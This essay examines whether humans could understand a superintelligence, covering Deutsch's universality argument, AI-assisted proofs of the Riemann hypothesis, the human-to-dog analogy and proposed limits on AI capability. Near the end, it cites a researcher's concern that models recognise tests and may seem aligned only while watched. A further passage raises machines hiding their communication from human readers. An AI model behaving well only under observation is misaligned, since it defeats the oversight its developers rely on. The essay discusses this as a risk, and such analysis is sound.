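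There is little room to improve on human performance when people can already find the best answer, as in tic-tac-toe or the number game. The same is true when the necessary information isn't available, as with a fair coin toss, which no one can predict better than a child. Most real tasks have some parts that could be done better and some that couldn't. An election forecast depends partly on events that haven't happened yet and partly on polls, history and economic data that someone could analyse better, so it's hard to say how close the Pros are to the limit. In medical research, a new drug still has to go through trials, but AI may be able to choose a much better drug to test.

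Writing is different because readers disagree about what counts as better. They do agree on some things, such as that a better manual leaves fewer people confused, and there we could measure the room for improvement in the usual way. For novels, there may be no single scale on which to place an upper limit.

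## Whether humans could understand whatever a superintelligence could

The physicist David Deutsch thinks human minds can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, a claim he calls universality. On this view, a machine might find proofs that people would never find, but people could understand any of those proofs after seeing them. If he is right, there is an upper limit to the kinds of understanding a mind can have, and people have already reached it, though machines could still be far ahead in speed and memory.

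### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made the claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him to explain his answer, and Deutsch divided it into one half about hardware and another about software. With its steps written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

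1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer, so it could run the program of any other mind.
4. Technology can give people whatever extra speed and memory they need.
5. Minds create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This method works on every subject, so any mind that uses it can explain whatever has an explanation.
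6. People use this method, so other minds can differ from them only in speed, memory and what they happen to know.

Alan Turing proved a version of the second step for idealised computers. The fifth comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and nobody has proved anything comparable for explanations. In *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a follower of Deutsch admits that Popper's supporters cannot yet define "explanation" or "criticism" precisely enough to program them.

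The argument needs the fifth step because a universal brain is not enough for understanding. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, and his follower thinks the same of dogs. So an ape's brain may be universal in Turing's sense, but apes still don't understand quantum theory. Deutsch (2019) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that skips this step. It infers from the fact that universal computers can imitate one another that "human brains can think anything that AGIs" (artificial general intelligences) "can". This inference treats carrying out a computation as the same thing as understanding it.

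### A superintelligence on paper

A person can follow a program's steps without understanding the result. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't give a computer understanding either.

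In Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, the rulebook contains the program of a superintelligence. If ordinary computer programs can be intelligent, then anyone who can follow such a program with paper and pencil is, in one sense, as powerful as any other mind, but extremely slow. The table shows how long it would take to work through one second of the program's thought by hand, without stopping to sleep, if that second requires 10¹⁵ operations (Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain) or a thousand times as many.

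| Who does the work | 10¹⁵ operations | 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one operation per second | 32 million years | 32 billion years |
| One person, one operation per minute | 1.9 billion years | 1.9 trillion years |
| 8 billion people, one operation per second each | 35 hours | 4 years |

The last row assumes that people could divide the work perfectly. One person doing one operation per second for 80 years would reproduce about 2.5 millionths of a second of the smaller program's thought.

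This person could carry out the whole program without understanding what it does. Each step is simple, such as multiplying two numbers and writing the result in a certain box, and the person doesn't need to know what the numbers represent. If the program was proving a theorem, the person might write out the whole proof without realising it. More speed would not help, because a person who used a fast enough computer to finish in a second would see even less of what was going on.

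A common reply to Searle is that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese even though the person does not. If so, the system on paper understands whatever the superintelligence understands, and the person is a small part of it, like a nerve cell in a brain. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But Einstein used his pencil to keep track of his own thoughts, while the person in the room is writing down someone else's.

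The person could still read the result. A superintelligence might write an explanation for human readers, who might understand it after enough study. The universality claim depends on whether they could, and the thought experiment doesn't settle that.

It does provide an argument for a different limit, on how much intelligence a program can get from a given amount of computing. Foresight Institute measures this by dividing intelligence in the ordinary sense, which includes speed, by the number of operations per second. If a program could improve this ratio without limit, the superintelligence in the room could eventually talk at normal speed while the person still did one operation per second. That is impossible, because even writing a 100-character reply takes 100 operations if each one adds a single character. So the ratio must have a limit, though the argument doesn't show how close the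 human brain is to it.

### Finite brains and lifetimes

Turing's universal machine has unlimited memory, which no brain has. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* compares Deutsch's view to the idea that all universal computers are equally capable. A 1995 laptop could in principle run a modern language model, given enough storage and time, but nobody would call it as capable as a data centre.

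Deutsch accepts part of this. He told Patel that he doesn't literally mean people can run "any" program, because people die and some calculations would outlast the universe. But he argues that people can speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes a machine faster. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* adds that a person with radical enhancements would have a different kind of intelligence, so their abilities would be little evidence of what humans can do.

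Both sides may be right, because they make different claims. A six-year-old can grow up to be a physicist, but nobody can explain semiconductor physics to her while she is still six. Similarly, an enhanced person might come to understand everything a superintelligence understands and still be unable to explain it to anyone else. Deutsch's fourth step is about what people could become, so it doesn't settle whether today's scientists could follow a superintelligence's reasoning.

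A difference in quantity can also act like a difference in kind. A reader who forgets each sentence of a detective novel after reading five more could understand every sentence but not work out who committed the murder. Taking notes would help only until the notes were longer than five sentences. A reader who differed only in having an ordinary memory could solve the case easily. Some scientific explanations might be beyond people in the same way that the murder is beyond the first reader.

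In any standard system of axioms, some short theorems have only very long proofs, and no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest proof can be. Some theorems that fit on one line must therefore have no proof in that system that a person could read in a lifetime. A mind with more time and memory could read some of these proofs. Deutsch could answer that a proof is not the same as an explanation, and that new axioms or concepts sometimes make a very long proof short. Both points are true, but the right concept might itself be hard for people to learn.

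Patel also asked about differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, which means they struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn about quantum computing. He thinks their culture and wishes, which he counts as software, hold them back. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait might lead different parents to treat both twins alike. This reply is weak because an unknown trait could explain away almost any result. Inherited differences between people wouldn't refute a claim about what is possible in principle, but they are a reason to take practical limits seriously.

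### Whether universality is all or nothing

Deutsch's supporters have another argument against higher kinds of understanding. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a mind can create either every kind of knowledge or none. Guessing and criticising work on any problem, so a mind that could use them on only some problems would be harder to build than one that could use them on all. The essay compares this to washing machines, which use general-purpose chips because they are cheaper than specialised ones. If people can already create every kind of knowledge, an AI could not have a higher kind of understanding.

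The essay argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, creates no knowledge because it can't learn to ride a bicycle or write a forum post. It credits the programmers with the creative work. A commenter replied with the example of Adam and Eve, two robot scientists that form hypotheses about yeast, design experiments to test them and run the experiments in an automated laboratory.

The AI of 2026 makes the all-or-nothing view harder to hold. In November, Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. One could say that Claude is a universal creator of knowledge, which on Deutsch's view would make it a person. One could also deny that the proof is new knowledge, but that seems wrong because nobody knew it before. The remaining option is that a system can create knowledge in some fields but not others. Partial universality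 would then be possible, and humans might be only partly universal too.

### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn is known for arguing that people may never be able to understand how brains produce consciousness. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he gives a simpler example of such a limit, which he calls cognitive closure. Bats find their way by echoes. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, McGinn argues that nobody can work out what this feels like to a bat just by thinking, and that only a being with similar experiences could know.

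McGinn accepts that people could learn what it is like to be a bat if someone gave them the bat's experiences. Deutsch similarly says that if a person lacked the part of the brain that love requires, a device that sent the same signals could replace it. This kind of closure doesn't give a superintelligence an advantage over people, because even a greater intelligence would need the experience.

McGinn thinks reality contains only so much to know, and guesses that humans are already about nine-tenths of the way to the limit of intelligence. He compares reality to checkers, where "once you know the rules there is nowhere else to go". But everyone who plays chess knows the rules, and programs still play far better than any person. McGinn's example of logic has the same problem. Mathematicians know the rules of logic but not everything that follows from them, and they still haven't proved the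 Riemann hypothesis.

If there are truths humans cannot understand, we shouldn't expect to be able to give a clear example of one. A chimpanzee could not list quantum theory among the things it doesn't understand. The lack of examples is therefore poor evidence that people can understand everything.

Deutsch thinks this kind of reasoning could protect any claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he compares a realm that only superhuman minds could explain to the realms of the Greek gods. He told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible has to explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable questions, which no general method can answer. Deutsch added that even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write the function down and study its properties, though they couldn't calculate all its values.

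He is right that we need a reason before calling a particular problem insoluble. But we do have a reason to think human understanding has limits in general, because brains are finite and evolved for other purposes. And something people cannot explain need not be supernatural, because another mind might be able to explain it.

People might also notice closure if machines kept giving correct answers for reasons that no human could follow, even after years of study with the machines' help. Mathematics is a good place to look for this, because people can check that an answer is correct before they understand it.

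### Understanding a counterexample after the fact

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. It proposed that if such a map is reversible in a small enough region around every point, it is reversible as a whole. In 2026, after the conjecture had been open for 87 years, the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that checking it takes only a brief calculation. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, so the map is reversible in a small region around each one. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it isn't reversible as a whole.

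The calculation doesn't show why such a map should exist. The determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, says that the example looks like a "massive miracle" when presented this way. Others later explained it geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation for himself in a way that needs fewer miracles, though some remarkable coincidences remain.

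People had failed for decades to find this counterexample, but once they had it, they soon understood most of it, as Deutsch would expect. Understanding is not always so complete. *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) works through a counterexample to a conjecture about shifted copies of a function, but as its title indicates, the counterexample is still only partly understood.

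### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

In August 2026, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line.

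Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At 17 million lines, it was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

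People now routinely check proofs without understanding them. McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs from an earlier OpenAI release and checked that they were consistent, without understanding any of them. But people still have to understand what a proof is supposed to prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines of Lean that state Alpöge's results, because no program can tell whether they mean what mathematicians intend. Some of these lines are about functions related to the one in the Riemann hypothesis. In two of them, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false by including zeros that aren't on the critical line.

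The length of the proof was a poor guide to how hard it would be to understand. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said a version in ordinary mathematical language would take 60,000 pages, after admitting that an earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. At a page an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, 60,000 pages would take 30 years to read. But five days after the release, a version with 76,000 lines of Lean appeared, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed it. At a line a minute, a full-time reader would need about 142 years for the original and less than eight months for the shorter version.

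Mathematicians can also already describe the proof's overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

1. A difficult estimate shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a bound throughout long stretches of numbers, and that such stretches occur as far out as we like.
2. If the function had a zero to the right of the line, it would conflict with this bound, so there are no such zeros.
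3. A known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which combines several existing tools from number theory. Experts have begun to explain the proof, and a talk by the mathematician Jack Thorne in Cambridge almost overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

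In March, Tao had expected that solving such a problem would take either new mathematics or a new link between fields. But Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue searched through chess moves. Zador is not a mathematician, and experts may find new ideas in the proof as they study it. If he is right, Claude's advantage was that it could search further and keep track of more, which is the kind of advantage that Deutsch's claim allows.

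De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count. We could define "proof" that way, but the computer checks would still show that the hypothesis is true. Their stronger point is that knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why.

These examples are an easy test of the universality claim, because people chose the problems and stated them in their own terms. A superintelligence that pursued its own questions might develop concepts with no human counterpart, and its results could be much harder to understand.

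### When proofs arrive faster than people can study them

Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and making the result part of the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two the most. The last is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable.

Polishing the explanation can make a proof harder to learn from. People tend to leave signs of where they struggled with a proof, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, which help readers see where to slow down. Tao says he came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by fighting through one of his 1991 papers and covering it with frustrated notes. AI-written proofs often cover trivial points at length and pass quickly over the most original ones. Sanderson (2026), a guest writer on Tao's blog, proposes giving mathematicians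 academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have received it for new proofs.

Even if people can understand any given result, they may not have time to understand all of them. Suppose AI produces 1,000 important proofs a year and mathematicians can absorb 100. After ten years, they would have a backlog of 9,000 proofs, each of which they could understand. Tao expects backlogs like this at every stage after the first. Deutsch could reply that people will use technology to think faster too, but they would have to speed up as much as the machines do just to stop the backlog from growing more quickly.

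## Whether a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to dogs

Mathematicians with a backlog of proofs can at least pick one and read it. A dog in a library can't do that with any of the books. People who think a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to dogs expect our position to be more like the dog's. Written out in steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

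1. Humans think better than dogs, not just faster.
2. That difference came from a limited biological change.
3. A comparable step above humans is possible.
4. So there could be a superintelligence that humans would understand and influence about as well as dogs understand and influence humans.

Comparing the size of the gap between a superintelligence and humans with the gap between humans and dogs assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has shown that it does. An IQ score gives a person's place relative to other people, and someone with 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If we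 can only rank minds this way, we can put a superintelligence above humans and humans above dogs, but we can't say that the two steps are the same size.

If we instead compared the steps by their effects, and called them comparable when the weaker mind is equally helpless in both cases, the third premise would already contain the conclusion. The analogy is therefore more useful as a hypothesis about what happens to the weaker mind when another mind has a large lead. To test it, we need to know what makes dogs so dependent on people.

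### Where the analogy comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the example of a dog to distinguish faster thinking from better thinking in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times the normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge called a mind that is like a person's but faster "weakly superhuman", and thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would be profoundly different. He added that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

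The example shows that speed alone wouldn't turn a dog into a person, but not that speed would do little for people, who can make a lot of progress in a thousand years. In 1026 nobody had a telescope, and less than a thousand years later physicists had quantum theory. Dogs have lived alongside people for at least 15,000 years without making similar progress.

In 2012, Hutter extended the comparison to dogs and worms, noting that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not just faster. He admitted we can't say exactly what makes humans more intelligent than dogs. It might be our ability to make technology, for example, or to change our surroundings on a large scale.

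Later speakers have made the comparison with different animals. In 2015, Elon Musk said that people might become something like a superintelligence's pet Labrador, if they were lucky. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), noting that gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions. In 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised anyone who wants to know what life is like for a less intelligent species to ask a chicken.

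People look after dogs, eat chickens and are wiping out gorillas, although they are far more capable than all three. So how the weaker side fares depends on what the stronger side wants and isn't determined by the size of the gap in ability. We can't learn what a machine would want by comparing brains.

### What dogs can do

The cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, carries out much of the brain's perception, learning and planning. Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues (2017) counted its neurons in several carnivores, including a golden retriever and a smaller dog. The table lists their counts beside estimates for other species, which come from different laboratories and methods.

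| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Brown bear | about 250 million |
| Dog | about 430 to 630 million |
| Chimpanzee | about 7 billion |
| Human | about 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 37 billion |

A person has about 30 times as many cortical neurons as a typical dog. But the pilot whale has more than twice as many as a person, so a high count isn't enough to produce human abilities.

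Tests of behaviour give a better idea of the gap. The psychologists John Pilley and Alliston Reid (2011) taught a border collie called Chaser the names of 1,022 objects over three years. In regular tests, they laid out 20 objects at random, out of the tester's sight so that nobody could give her hints, and asked for them by name. She fetched at least 18 of the 20 each time. She could also combine names with commands to pick up a toy, touch it with her nose or put a paw on it. When asked for a name she had never heard, she chose the one unfamiliar object in the pile.

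Pilley trained Chaser for four to five hours a day, or almost five hours per name. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues (2016) estimate that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, which is nearly six new words for every day of life. People learn most of them from ordinary conversation and reading. The bigger difference is in what people do with words. Nobody could have told Chaser what happened last Tuesday, or what to do if the house caught fire next week.

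Dogs are unusually good at reading human gestures. Brian Hare and colleagues (2002) hid food under one of two containers, then looked at, tapped or pointed to the right one. Dogs followed these hints more reliably than chimpanzees or human-raised wolves did. Emily Bray and colleagues (2021) tested 375 puppies at about eight weeks old, before they had much experience of people. Many already followed a pointing finger, and genes explained over 40% of the differences in how well the puppies did this.

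This skill gives dogs a reputation for intelligence that they don't fully deserve. In *In What Sense Are Dogs Special?* (2018), Stephen Lea and Britta Osthaus compared them with other carnivores such as cats, other social hunters such as hyenas and dolphins, and other domestic animals such as horses and pigeons. For each thing dogs could do, some other species could do it about as well. Lea and Osthaus concluded that dog cognition "does not look exceptional".

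The first premise still holds up well. Chaser's training shows that a dog can learn more human language than most people would expect, but another thousand years of it would probably have taught her only the names of more toys. It's much harder to say what ability she lacked.

### Apes and small children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got about 35%.

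Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a particular talent for learning from others, rather than being more intelligent than apes in every way. This talent later gives them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because humans ran the social tests for both groups, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues (2012) gave the same tasks to baboons and macaques, which did about as well as the apes on most of them despite having much smaller brains. The tasks may therefore have been too coarse to detect important differences between species.

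Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a deeper difference in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They think animals notice how things look and behave, but only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. In one test of this, an animal sees two circles and must then choose between a pair of squares and a triangle paired with a star. The squares are the right answer because they are the same as each other, just as the circles are. Penn and colleagues argue that even animals that pass may be responding to how varied each picture looks. People can go much further and see, for example, that a family quarrel resembles a trade war.

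More than twenty commentaries appeared with the paper. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton defended the reasoning of crows and their relatives, and Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) later found some support for their side. They trained two hooded crows to match pictures that shared a colour, shape or number, and the crows then passed the harder test with pairs without being trained on it. Another commentator, Gary Lupyan, suggested that words and other symbols might produce the human ability instead of depending on it. Chimpanzees that have learned plastic tokens for "same" and "different" pass the test with pairs, while other chimpanzees usually fail.

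In 2023, Holyoak, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that such models did much worse when the problems used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, so the ability was fragile at the time. Still, if reasoning about relations was the step that took humans beyond other animals, machines seem to be taking the same step. That isn't evidence for or against another step above it. There is no such step if Deutsch is right that humans can already understand anything.

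### How much biology had to change

The second premise fits dogs badly. Humans and dogs last shared an ancestor around 90 million years ago, and both lines have evolved since. Dogs are not an earlier stage of human evolution, so we can't learn from a dog's brain how few changes it takes to make a human one.

Chimpanzees are a better case. Their line split from ours only about six or seven million years ago, and the two genomes differ in little more than 1% of the letters we can align. The human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's, but the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that it contains about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. On her account, it is a scaled-up primate brain.

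Some of the genetic changes may have been small. Only humans have the gene *ARHGAP11B*. When Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmosets, which are small monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent.

A fairly limited change probably separated humans from other apes, though it took millions of years of evolution. There are now over 8 billion people and perhaps 200,000 or 300,000 wild chimpanzees. If tripling the size of the brain led to that difference, this is some reason to think a modest improvement in a mind can have enormous consequences. But people had brains much like ours long before they began to farm, so something besides the brain must have changed.

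### How much of the gap is culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the missing part is culture that accumulates. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that individual humans could not survive by intelligence alone in most places where people live. They survive because each generation learns what earlier ones found out, often without knowing why it works.

One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed to the Arctic in 1845 with some of the best equipment in the world. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for centuries, knew how to build snow houses, make warm clothing and catch seals at their breathing holes, but the sailors couldn't work all this out in time. About sixty years later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Netsilik and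 came home safely. The comparison is imperfect, because Amundsen had only six companions to feed.

An experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) shows how knowledge can build up in one species and not in others. They gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and nursery-school children a three-stage puzzle box. Each stage required completing the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53. But in five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who received the most help got furthest.

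Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a brain has to be able to use what a culture offers. Animals that grow up in human culture don't develop human-level abilities. In the 1940s and 1950s, a couple raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home, and she learned to say about four words. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers and symbols, did much better at understanding speech. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave him 660 unfamiliar requests, such as to put one object in another, and he carried out 72% of them correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Unlike Kanzi, though, the girl went on to learn much more.

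If Henrich is even partly right, the dog analogy is flawed because it compares a dog's brain with a human brain plus the discoveries of thousands of generations. Franklin's men had human brains too, but they needed such discoveries to survive on King William Island.

This weakens the second premise. A limited biological change allowed knowledge to accumulate, but only over a very long time. A modest improvement in an AI's design wouldn't by itself put the AI as far above us as we are above dogs.

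Even if the gap comes from accumulated culture, it could open faster with machines, because they can copy what they learn directly instead of teaching each new generation from the beginning. If every generation added 1% to what the last one knew, knowledge would grow about 177-fold in 520 generations. At 25 years per generation, that would take people 13,000 years, which is longer than the history of farming. If a generation of AI systems lasted a week, it would take them ten years. These figures are invented, and slow experiments would hold the machines back, but the possible difference in speed makes the cultural explanation less than reassuring.

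We also have an advantage over dogs, because AI systems have learned from human writing and people can read much of what they write. Dogs have never been able to take part in human culture in this way.

### What people have that dogs never had

The wolves that first came near human camps did not know what would follow. People, by contrast, have been arguing about superintelligence since at least 1965 and may still be able to decide whether to build it. They can also record what a system does, compare its behavior from one day to the next, and use computers to check some of its work.

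For now, humans are also more like dog breeders than dogs in their relationship to AI, because people choose its training data, its rewards and when to stop training. Humans bred dogs, and dogs never had comparable control over which human traits were rewarded.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to doubt how much control we have as the designers of AI. It argues that models are becoming so good at recognising their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Models may seem more and more aligned, meaning that they want what people intend, even when they aren't. A dog breeder doesn't have to worry that a puppy will recognise a test and behave well only until it is sold. If the researcher is right, we could lose our advantage as AI's designers before AI is far ahead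 of us.

Another difference is that AI is ahead of people in some things and behind in others, while the analogy seems to assume a machine that is ahead in everything. *AI #197*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but says it took steps backwards on many forms of usefulness. The researcher adds that language models still need far more data than people do to become competent, and learn only superficially after training.

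But humans aren't better than dogs at everything either. Dogs have about twice as many kinds of working smell receptor as people, and airports and police forces rely on them for work no officer can do. Their sense of smell gives dogs hardly any control over their lives, because people are better at the things that determine who is in charge, such as planning, making tools and cooperating in large numbers. Similarly, if an AI were clumsy with its hands and slow to learn to drive, but much better than people at strategy, software and persuasion, its weaknesses might not protect us. As the OpenAI researcher puts it, the models' inefficiency does not imply that their ability to steer the world will stop growing.

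### How much people could still follow

Hutter predicts that people who stay outside a society of rapidly improving machines would soon be unable to have an intelligent conversation with it. The machines might slow down to a pace people could follow, but a human brain can take in only so much information. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words. If a machine produced a million words of thought every second, that day of reading would cover about an eighth of a second of its output.

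He also argues that outsiders might see no sign of a highly intelligent society. Machines would have good reasons to store and send information as compactly as possible, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it.

These arguments show that people couldn't follow everything, but not that they couldn't understand the parts that matter to them. Managers of large companies already can't read every email, and a machine that can compress a message can also write it out in full. But people would depend on that machine, or on other machines, to choose what to show them and to describe it honestly.

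Dogs understand some of what people do. They learn routines, moods and hundreds of signals, and many can tell from a suitcase that someone is leaving. But a dog can't ask where its owner is going, or check whether the answer is true. People can ask questions and check the answers. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis in millions of lines of code, mathematicians could begin to work out an explanation of the proof. Unless language and science stop working above some level of intelligence, we should expect to understand a superintelligence much better than dogs understand us, although perhaps too slowly to be much use in a crisis.

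### Losing to a mind that people can understand

In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men while the emperor's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Both sides had the same kind of brain, and Atahualpa would have understood all of the Spanish plan if someone had explained it to him the day before. The Spanish had horses, steel and guns, and they knew that Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler in a similar way. Disease and civil war had also weakened the Inca.

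A small advantage, repeated many times, can therefore produce a large gap in power without any difference in kind. Suppose a contest has many separate rounds, one side has a 55% chance of winning each, and whoever wins the most rounds wins overall. The stronger side wins about 84% of the time over 101 rounds, and more than 99.9% of the time over 1,001. Real conflicts are less tidy, and an early disaster can end one before the stronger side's advantage adds up. But a machine that makes slightly better decisions thousands of times a day could pull ahead without doing anything people would find mysterious.

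By the DeepMind definition, a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of expert planners, and do so about ten times faster. It follows almost directly that we should expect it to outplan us if it opposed us. The dog analogy adds little to this argument except a vivid picture.

The analogy is less reliable about influence, because dogs have more influence over people than their intelligence would suggest. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019) found that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. Raising the eyebrow gives dogs a sad, childlike look that people respond to, and the researchers think people's preference for this look helped the muscle evolve. Hinton often cites the example of a baby, who gets its mother to do a great deal because evolution made her care about it. In 2025 he suggested that developers try to build something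 like a maternal instinct into AI.

This kind of influence lasts only as long as the stronger side keeps caring. Even a loving owner decides where a dog lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies. Breeders who admired flat faces have produced pugs that struggle to breathe. If people had only a pet's influence over a superintelligence, they might be comfortable, but they would have lost control of their future.

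### Proposals to choose a limit

A similar worry has led to proposals for a deliberate upper limit. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, said in October that we may want to limit how intelligent future systems can become. The conference's rules didn't allow him to name them. He noted that a strict enough limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

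On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the proposal openly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports building more intelligent AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the main reason, which is that even if developers align AI perfectly, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Humans would then be close to the position of a dog with a loving owner.

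Altman and Brockman propose that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, and that nobody should cross a threshold without first showing that there are enough safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That seems a sensible place to start, since people might be able to supervise a system without understanding everything it knows, and could lose control of one they understood quite well.

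To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before it gets any further training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, then

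perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The average inside the brackets is called the pretraining loss, so a limit on either the loss or the perplexity also limits the other.

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", a description that is open to Brock's objection to treating intelligence as an amount. But the objection doesn't defeat every limit. A rule against using any mineral harder than topaz would work on the Mohs scale, because it needs only a ranking. A rule that AI may be only so far above people also needs a measure of distance and a place for people on the scale. Perplexity is a poor way to place them. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were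 better than people at predicting the next word. On this measure, AI passed us years ago, when it was far less capable than people at most things.

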